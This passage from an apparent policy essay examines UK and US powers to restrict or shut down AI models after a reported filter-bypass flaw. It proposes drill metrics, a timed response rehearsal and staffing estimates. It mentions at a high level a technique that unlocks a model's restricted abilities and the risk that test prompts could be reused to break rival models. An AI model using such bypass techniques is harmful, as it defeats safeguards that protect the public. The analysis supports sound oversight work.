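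The clause probably wouldn't have applied to the June flaw either. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone had already compromised an important computer system, that AI had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness but not an attack. Unlike the US AI Kill Switch Act, though, the British clause clearly covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm.

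The clause also protects the company less than it first appears to. The minister would have to give Parliament reasons for a shutdown within seven days. When officials act on a suspected breach of the preparation rules, the company must be given written reasons and told of its right to go to the High Court, but the clause doesn't clearly extend that duty to a shutdown direction.

By early September, UK ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister direct certain organisations, such as providers of essential services, to stop using a particular supplier's product. The direction would have to give a start time and a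 reasonable period for any action it required. The minister would also have to give reasons, and to consult the organisation and the supplier first, except where national security prevented it. Such a direction could end a power station's use of a risky model without switching the model off for everyone, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from using the model elsewhere.

In October the UK government said that it would look at how companies could report near misses, and that its cybersecurity centre and AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents (HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026)). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that an amendment followed on 19 October to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen. Near misses would be especially useful for replays,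 which otherwise have few cases to draw on.

The government also proposed broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to make developers test their models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine these powers. The complaint is fair, since ministers might one day use them in a hurry.

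### What to measure

A drill needs to produce results that can be compared with those of the next drill. The table gives five measures and, where possible, their values for the June order.

| Measure | How to count it | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Time to verify a report | From its arrival until an independent tester reproduces the flaw or fails to | No published independent test |
| Share of legitimate users cut off | Permitted users who lose access, out of all permitted users | 100% |
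| Share of barred users missed | Barred users who keep access, out of all barred users | 0% |
| Time to restore service | From the cut-off until permitted users have access again | About 18 days for Fable 5 |
| Agreement between independent assessors | How often separate teams reach the same decision from the same evidence | Unknown; the company and officials disagreed sharply |

It's easy to do well on either of the two user measures alone. Suppose a live drill has 10,000 made-up accounts, and the mock order bars 4,000 of them. A company that switches everything off misses no barred users but cuts off all 6,000 permitted ones. Another company blocks accounts by country, misses 900 barred users (22.5%) and cuts off 120 permitted ones (2%). Officials would need both figures, and a view of how dangerous the model is, to say which result is better.

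A high agreement rate can also mislead, because most reports will be harmless. Suppose two teams review the same 50 reports. Both want to act on five and both dismiss 37, while each wants to act on four that the other dismisses. They agree on 42 of the 50, or 84%. But each team wants to act on only nine reports, or 18%, and two teams choosing at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time (0.18² + 0.82² ≈ 0.70).

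Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by measuring how far the teams got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. Here it is (0.84 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.46 using unrounded figures, which is less than halfway. The teams agreed on only five of the 13 reports that at least one of them considered an emergency, so the decision still depends heavily on which team is on duty.

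### The June case against the clock

The rehearsal below uses invented deadlines. It assumes that Amazon's report reached officials at 8 pm on Thursday 11 June, since accounts place the call that night but differ on the details.

| Deadline | Step | Does the outcome depend on a disputed fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 8 pm | Log the report, get the prompts from Amazon and alert Anthropic | No |
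| Thursday, 10 pm | Ask Anthropic which restrictions it can apply tonight | Partly: nobody has independently checked its claim that it couldn't sort users by nationality |
| Friday, 8 am | Run the prompts on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 | Yes: whether the technique unlocks more than Amazon found |
| Friday, noon | Choose a measure and write a page of reasons | Yes: how serious the flaw is, and whether a China-linked group has access |
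| Friday, 2 pm | Start the measure | Yes: whether Anthropic would have agreed to it |
| Monday, 5 pm | Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it | Yes: the same questions, with better evidence |
| Friday 19 June, 2 pm | The measure expires unless officials justify it again | Yes: whether a danger remains |

By 10 pm on Thursday, officials know that an order based on nationality would shut off the models for everyone, so they can ask instead whether Anthropic could send all programming requests to Opus 4.8.

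At noon on Friday, the decision on Fable 5 depends on the overnight tests:

- **The technique gives attackers nothing new.** Fable 5 stays online, and Anthropic gets a deadline for repairing the filter. This is where Anthropic's account leads.
- **The technique unlocks the abilities of Mythos.** Officials suspend Fable 5 unless the testers are confident that sending programming requests to Opus 4.8 closes the hole. This is where David Sacks's account leads.
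- **The testers don't know yet.** Programming requests go to Opus 4.8 over the weekend while they keep working.

The third result is the most likely, because one night is enough time to repeat Amazon's findings but probably not to explore what else the technique might do.

Mythos 5 needs a separate decision, since only the suspicion of Chinese access could justify restricting it. If officials could identify the account, Anthropic would suspend only that account. If they had strong evidence but could not identify the account, they might stop access for all partners and readmit each one after a check. If they had only a rumour, Mythos 5 would remain available. Officials also have to tell a cleared member of Anthropic's staff about the suspicion by noon, or leave it out of their reasons.

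The dispute over whether Amodei refused a reasonable request matters less here. The answer determines whether officials need an order, but the deadline is 2 pm either way. If he did refuse in real life, though, officials would have had no law clearly suited to ordering a partial restriction, and might have sent the same export control letter.

In this rehearsal, the restriction starts 18 hours after the report. Fable 5 actually went offline after about 26 hours, so checking the evidence first doesn't have to be slower. If the review on Monday had found that Anthropic was right, programmers would have lost the model for three days instead of 18 days. If it had found that the government was right, the restriction might have lasted until the new classifier was ready on 30 June, but people using Fable 5 for other work could have kept using it.

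The rehearsal benefits from hindsight. Its testers already know which rival models to try, and Amazon's prompts arrive without delay. A fair test would keep the same deadlines but use a case the participants hadn't seen.

### How much do successful drills prove?

Suppose a procedure passes every one of *n* independent drills. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

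*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successful drills in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even after ten perfect drills, a procedure could still fail about one time in four. Lowering the highest plausible failure rate to 5% would take nearly 15 years of perfect drills held every three months. A single failure in 30 drills would raise that rate from 9.5% to about 15%.

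Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the drills being independent and similar to real emergencies. Ten drills with the same company and scenario are closer to one independent test than to ten. Companies that volunteer are also likely to be cooperative, and to have a tested off switch and a friendly contact in government. In June, by contrast, the company was in court with the government and thought the order was wrong.

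Organisers can make drills harder without holding more of them. They can start one without warning on a Friday afternoon or include a company whose lawyers object. They could also keep the scenario secret, just as a testbed NIST launched in July evaluates models on data withheld from developers. A failed drill is more informative than a passed one because it shows what needs repair. But if officials punish companies for failing, the companies will ask for easier drills.

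### Staff, computers and clearances

An agency that promises to test a report overnight needs night staff. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week. After holidays, illness and training, one employee covers perhaps 33 of those hours, so each desk needs about five people. Three desks, for a tester, an engineer who deals with the company and a lawyer, would need 15 people. If each person costs $250,000 a year, which is an invented figure, the total is $3.75 million, more than a third of the $10 million annual budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Keeping the lawyers on call at home would cut the cost.

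Britain has more money for this kind of work. Its Budget included £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The comparison with CAISSI is rough because the £120 million may cover several years and many other tasks.

Running Amazon's few prompts takes very little computing power, but finding out what else the technique unlocks could take thousands of attempts. A developer's automatic monitoring might close the testers' accounts before they finish. The agency needs to arrange special accounts in advance, along with access to a version of each model without the usual filters. It also needs rival developers to agree not to keep its prompts. Otherwise, checking whether GPT-5.5 has the same weakness would give OpenAI a secret method for breaking into Anthropic's model. The agency can avoid this problem with an open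 model such as Kimi K2.7 by running it on its own machines.

Security clearances take the most planning because background checks can take months. The agency's testers need clearances to see intelligence about who may be using a model, and so do several people at each developer. If only the chief executive has a clearance, officials can tell him that they suspect a particular customer, but he can't tell the engineer who could check that customer's account.
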